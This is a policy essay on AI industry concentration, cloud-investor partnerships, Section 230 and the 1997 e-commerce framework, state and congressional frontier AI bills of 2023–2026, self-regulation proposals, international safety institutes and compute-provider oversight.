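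An FTC study published in January 2025 found that these three partnerships shared many features with acquisitions, including rights to revenue, some control over the developer, exclusivity, and access to confidential information. The developers also promised to spend money on their investors' clouds. Suppose a hyperscaler invests $4 billion and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the hyperscaler's cloud. The hyperscaler gets a stake in the developer and $3 billion in cloud sales, while competing clouds lose the chance to bid for the work.

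Discourse Magazine reports that Republican FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the report because it speculated about future harm. President Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman that month. The study was an inquiry rather than a case against the companies, so it did not require them to change anything.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed several of the partnerships as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that it had no grounds to investigate Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic. In March 2025 it closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. These decisions were about whether merger law applied, so they don't establish that the partnerships were harmless.

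Companies can also get most of what they want from a startup without acquiring it. When OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to license its technology. Cognition then bought the rest of the company. Merger authorities would catch more of these deals if Congress required companies to report large investments, licences and group hirings before they took effect, whether or not control changed hands.

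Exclusivity has become less of a concern since the FTC's study, because the largest developers have added suppliers. But Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and most of the big cloud companies now have a stake in more than one developer. An authority that reviews each deal separately could easily miss the deals' combined effect.

### The case for relying on competition

Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that constant turnover among companies and ideas produces innovation. He mainly argues against government ownership, and accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better alternative. But his argument is also relevant to access rules, because regulators would need to decide in advance which services are essential and what price is fair.

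Lockwood asks how anyone could see little competition in one of the most fiercely contested races in the industry's history. The market for models has changed quickly enough to support him. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that customers may face a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has power over them for a few months. That is a real risk for a startup whose product works well with only one model, but much less of a risk for one that can use several, as Windsurf could.

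In *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, the consultancy Fideres expects businesses to become locked in as they build workflows and agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, around one company's model. Open-weight models should limit this, because any cloud can run them. Yet Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research that closed models have about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. These figures don't prove lock-in, since customers may prefer closed models for their quality, but they show that cheaper open-weight models have not taken much business from the leaders.

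Thierer's argument is less convincing for cloud computing. The same three companies have led that market for years, and few British customers switch providers. New competitors such as CoreWeave have grown, but CoreWeave's customers include Microsoft and Google, and Nvidia is among its investors.

Lockwood adds that AI companies could move to countries with lighter rules, whereas an electric utility has to stay near its customers. This applies more to training than to sales, because a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and chips but has to follow European law to sell cloud services in Europe. The Data Act will therefore provide useful evidence after January 2027. If British customers still rarely switch and European customers switch more often, the case for portability rules will be much stronger.

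### If the AI boom ends

The case for relying on competition depends on competitors surviving. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, thinks a crash could resemble the fibre bust and suggests that the buyers might instead be utilities and infrastructure funds looking for cheap assets.

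After the telecoms crash, Level 3 and SAVVIS bought failing competitors and became stronger challengers, but in 2005 two large telephone companies took over AT&T and MCI. If an AI crash led to similar sales, the hyperscalers would have an advantage as buyers because they have profitable businesses outside AI. But they have also spent heavily on AI, so a crash might leave them with less cash than they have now.

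Creditors would be under more pressure to sell chips quickly than they were with fibre. At the rate chips have been improving, those tied up in a bankruptcy for two years lose about 40 percent of their value compared with new ones. The buyer would probably be a company that already knew how to run them. Buildings and power connections, which last much longer, are the parts that would suit the buyers Nandlall has in mind.

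American authorities can block a sale that reduces competition, but their merger guidelines make an exception for a failing company that has looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. In a crash, several companies might qualify at once. Officials could prepare by deciding how long the search must last and by requiring sellers to offer buildings and chips separately, so that more buyers could bid. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. Congress would have to approve the money before other buyers took the best sites.

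## Rules for frontier models, 2023–2026

A developer that rents its chips on fair terms can still train a dangerous model with them. Whether the government should step in before such a model comes out is a separate dispute. Opponents of strict rules often cite Section 230, the liability rule in the 1996 US Telecommunications Act, and the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a 1997 White House policy paper.

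### Section 230 and the 1997 framework

Congress enacted Section 230 on 8 February 1996. Under the statute, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous reader's letter can sue the newspaper that prints it, but if the reader posts the same words on a message board, the victim can sue the reader and not the board's owner. The owner is also not liable for deleting posts in good faith.

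Section 230's protection doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or the privacy of communications, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. States can still enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230. Congress also declared a general policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

AI developers would probably get much less protection from Section 230 than Facebook did. The law covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A chatbot composes its answers, so its developer would have a hard time arguing that they came entirely from someone else. Giving AI companies the same immunity would probably take a new law.

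The White House framework was broader but had less legal force. Under its principles, business should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where law was necessary, it should be simple, predictable and consistent across borders, and officials should not assume that telephone and broadcasting rules would suit the internet. The White House released President Clinton's statement, *President on Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), on 1 July. According to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), he told the heads of federal departments to be guided by these principles. That instruction did not bind Congress or the states, and a later president could drop it.

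"A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce" particularly opposed new taxes, licensing requirements and price regulation, but it accepted government action to ensure competition, protect privacy and prevent fraud. For electronic payments, it recommended monitoring experiments case by case at first. It added that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run, and that government might have to ensure the "safety and soundness" of payment systems. Even in 1997, the administration allowed for safety rules where a failure could hurt many people.

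### Repeating the 1990s

Thierer wants Congress to treat AI as it treated the early internet. *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, published by the R Street Institute, where he works, proposes specific policies for doing so. Developers could release new systems unless opponents showed why they shouldn't. Congress would not create an AI agency or require licences, existing agencies would remove old rules, and federal law would override conflicting state rules.

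The institute's evidence is the success of the American digital economy, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, a tenth of GDP. Of the world's 25 largest digital companies, 18 are American. These figures show that the industry succeeded under light regulation, but they can't separate the effect of policy from that of a large home market or plentiful investment.

A better argument in the essay comes from Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser who helped write the framework. He warned in 1999 that any policy tied to a particular technology would be "outmoded before it is enacted". The FCC's trouble extending telephone rules to broadband suggests he was largely right.

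Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, take the opposite view of the decades of restraint. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", the untidy code that programmers accept to finish a product on time and must later rewrite. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing suitable new ones. They argue that Congress never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud services and data brokers, all of which AI companies now depend on. They want a new expert agency to cover competition and data protection as well as safety testing.

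The comparison with debt partly supports Thierer, because borrowing can be sensible. In 1997 nobody knew which online businesses would last, so waiting had value. By 2012, when Facebook bought Instagram, officials knew much more, and the case for waiting was weaker. Someone can therefore think that Clinton's framework was right for its time and that Congress should have acted ten years later.

Regulatory debt explains the safety problem less well. A good privacy law in 2005 would not have helped anyone test whether a model can assist cyberattacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that special rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary now; their main objection is to stopping there. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, draws a simpler lesson in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress "failed on social media" by letting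 companies regulate themselves.

### State laws

State legislators acted before Congress did. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits before releasing a model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

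California's next law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and leaves developers to decide whether to release a model. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. New York's RAISE Act does much the same.

The weakness of such laws is that each company writes its own framework. If a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, officials can point to a broken promise, but they have little to enforce against a developer that promises very little. Someone also has to check that companies keep their promises, so California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that these choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

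Illinois lawmakers went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that do this kind of work.

### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. That month the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

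Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. LawAI, a legal research group, called the authority behind the order potentially questionable and objected that the company had no due process. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

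The government could act quickly when Congress had passed nothing, and if the danger was serious, waiting for a bill would have been reckless. That justifies an emergency order, but not an informal settlement whose terms other companies can't rely on.

NSF created the same problem in 1990, when it used an unpublished letter to let ANS sell commercial access to the backbone. ANS's competitors could not ask for equal terms because they didn't know the terms existed. In 2026, a third developer with a similar model could not tell whether to expect an order or what it would have to promise to get one lifted. Outsiders also can't check whether a company is keeping its promises if they haven't seen them.

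Officials had a better excuse for secrecy in 2026 than NSF did, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help criminals. But they could withhold those details and still publish the name of the model, the legal authority, the general kind of risk, the company's commitments and an expiry date.

Publication would matter even more if the government had a financial stake in the companies. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. With such a stake, the government could lose money by restricting those companies' models and gain by restricting a competitor's.

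Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three proposals in Congress

The current bills grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

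On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two other proposals followed.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Date | First version 23 July 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Outline 19 November 2026, then a discussion draft |
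| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The dates come from LegiScan, Targeted News Service and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The other details come from Hashim and colleagues. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

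The July version of FRONTIER sorted developers by size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have further duties, including publishing a safety framework and undergoing a yearly independent audit.

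Magaziner's warning applies to the first test, because equally capable models will fall below a fixed threshold as training gets more efficient. The spending test should last longer because the leading developers' budgets have been growing, but it would not cover a small company that copied their methods cheaply.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities and require human oversight of the work. In effect, that would let it ban fully automated AI research.

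Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, as a private auditor might. But the Commerce Department would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that AI companies hire, and Lockwood's doubts about government pay apply too. The bill's timetable is also a difficulty, because although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take 18 months to start.

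Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

### The dispute over state law

The June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three states' laws on frontier developers, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave several state measures in place, including SB 315 in Illinois.

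DLA Piper's reading seems more likely for SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the draft applied to rules on developing AI and left states free to regulate its use. A state could therefore have kept a law on AI in advertising, one of the Examiner's examples, but an audit requirement for developers regulates development. The July bill limited the override to three functions, and by December the sponsors of all three proposals had dropped any override of stronger state laws.

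Supporters of one national standard want to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a "patchwork of state regulations". This is reasonable because a developer normally sells the same model in every state. Two states could require incompatible tests, or one could require a company to publish something that another told it to keep secret. Duplication alone is a weaker complaint, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford to file a similar report in several states, and the state laws mostly don't apply to small companies.

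Section 230 is a useful precedent, but it doesn't support a simple ban on state rules, because Congress set a federal rule and overrode only the state laws inconsistent with it. A three-year override would work differently if the federal duties started late, because with an 18-month delay like the SAFE AI Act's, developers would spend half of the three years under neither set of rules.

Congress could avoid this gap by making each override begin only when the matching federal duty does. It could also let a company satisfy several states with one federal audit while leaving those states free to require more. Developers would have less certainty, because a single large state could still set a stricter standard for the whole country.

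### Testing before release

The early internet offers little guidance on testing before release, because people could usually correct its main failures afterwards. Operators could remove a worm from infected machines and send customers a fix. Banks could refund faulty electronic payments, which is partly why case-by-case monitoring made sense in 1997.

A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. But it can't take back instructions a user has already copied, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing therefore matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights or gives many people access to a dangerous new ability.

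Regulators don't yet have all the tests they would need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's published blueprint for federal law because requirements such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Without an agreed method, an auditor may check that a company followed its own procedures but learn little about the model.

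This suggests starting with duties that need no new science, such as incident reports and access for evaluators. Officials could use what they learn to write common tests, and only then require models to pass them before release. Illinois and the White House are instead requiring auditors first. That could still work, because auditors will improve the methods by using them, but a clean report might give false reassurance in the meantime. Auditors should list in each report the dangers they could not test for.

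Waiting also does harm. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, so a three-month delay leaves some systems exposed for three months longer. Regulators could reduce this harm by letting a small group of defenders use the model while testing continues.

### An industry self-regulator

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

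This is close to what the 1997 framework recommended. Members' fees could fund higher salaries than a government agency could offer, and the body could revise a technical test without waiting for a new law.

But FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves its work. Better Markets, an advocacy group, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. A similar body for AI created now would have no comparable federal law to enforce and no agency to oversee it.

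Having few members would cause another problem. FINRA supervises thousands of firms, so it can expel one without endangering itself. If five developers funded an AI regulator equally, expelling one would cost the regulator a fifth of its income, and each developer would have a strong influence over the rules it had to follow.

ICANN opened its board meetings to the public only after the Commerce Department told it to, which shows what outside supervision can add. An AI self-regulator would need a similar supervisor from the start, with power to reject its rules and overrule its decisions. Once Congress had created a federal agency for this, the self-regulator could still do much of the technical work, but it would no longer be a way to avoid federal regulation.

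### Distributed institutions or a central body

In September 2026 leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on frontier AI, including mandatory testing before release. They also suggested exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models gained certain abilities.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but is wary of the new institution. He points out that nobody runs the whole internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out IP addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names.

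Komaitis's best example is security. After the 1988 worm, experts set up a coordination centre in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Separate response teams appeared in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they formed an association, FIRST, to share information. Komaitis wants the new national AI safety institutes to develop in the same way, with common methods, so that a laboratory in Nairobi could compare its results with those from London. A researcher in Nairobi might also notice language problems that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

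More evaluators catch more faults. If each institute has a 60 percent chance of spotting a particular danger, three working independently have a 94 percent chance of spotting it between them. The advantage shrinks if they all use the same tests. Wider access also increases the risk of theft. If each institute has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a model, 20 of them have an 18 percent chance per year of at least one leak. Komaitis would require institutes to prove that they can handle frontier systems securely, and they could reduce the risk further by running tests on the developer's own computers.

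The internet comparison is much weaker on enforcement. A network that ignored the shared technical standards could not exchange traffic, so its owner had a strong reason to follow them. A developer that ignores a safety standard still has a working model, and may release it sooner than a more careful competitor. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. An institute can therefore test a frontier model only if one of a few companies lets it.

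Distributed institutes suit research, testing and incident reports, but somebody with legal power has to guarantee their access to models and act on what they find. For now that means national governments, especially in the countries where the developers are based. A central body could help by comparing results and bringing governments together. Giving it power over model releases would be much harder, since the United States and China would both have to accept its decisions.

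### More competitors and easier oversight

Officials could also learn about frontier training from the companies that supply the computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering laws. Providers would secure the models they host, keep records of large jobs, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, cut off those who broke the rules.

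Cloud providers already have much of the information. They know from billing how much computing a customer uses, and they could probably use basic technical data to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data went into a model or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, had started to set up such a system for foreign customers.

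A system that relies on computing providers' records is easier to run when there are few providers, but competition policy usually aims for more. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If fifty companies shared it, officials would need records from all fifty, and a developer might hide a large job by dividing it. Under a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, a developer could split a job of 3 × 10^26 evenly among four providers, so that each ran only 0.75 × 10^26. Slow connections between distant data centres make this difficult, but perhaps not impossible.

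Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to do little harm to competition, because it would apply only to jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They are probably right about the cost to small customers, but that leaves open whether a more competitive cloud market would be harder to supervise.

Concentration also weakens oversight in some ways. Google would have to report on its own AI developers, and Amazon on Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. Either company would lose a lot of money by cutting off a major customer. Google's records would also show how much computing its competitor Anthropic was using, and when.

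Many competition measures would not change the number of providers. Rules on switching and equal treatment, for example, can help customers while the same few companies continue to run the data centres. The conflict arises mainly when governments break up cloud companies or help new ones enter the market, and officials could reduce it in several ways.

| Measure | How it serves both aims | Main cost |
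|---|---|---|
| Base duties on the size of the job, not the provider | Covers every large training run but spares small clouds without one | A newcomer must build a reporting system before it can serve its first large customer |
| Have one agency add up each customer's use across providers | Reveals split jobs without making clouds share records with competitors | The agency holds commercial secrets that thieves would want |
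| Register sales of advanced chips | Works with any number of clouds, because few companies make the chips | Shows who owns chips but not what they are used for |
| Send outside auditors to companies that use their own chips | Treats Google's developers like those that rent | Needs skilled auditors, who are scarce |

The reporting costs would burden newcomers most. A system that costs $2 million a year equals 2 percent of sales for a provider with $100 million in sales, but only 0.002 percent for one with $100 billion. The government could supply the software free, as long as someone kept it up to date.

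A duty to treat customers equally could clash with a duty to cut off dangerous ones. A cloud company might cite safety when it wanted to get rid of a competitor. Regulators could require a written reason and a quick outside review for every refusal. In an emergency the provider could cut off service first, but it would have to restore service and pay compensation if the reviewer found that the danger was a pretext.
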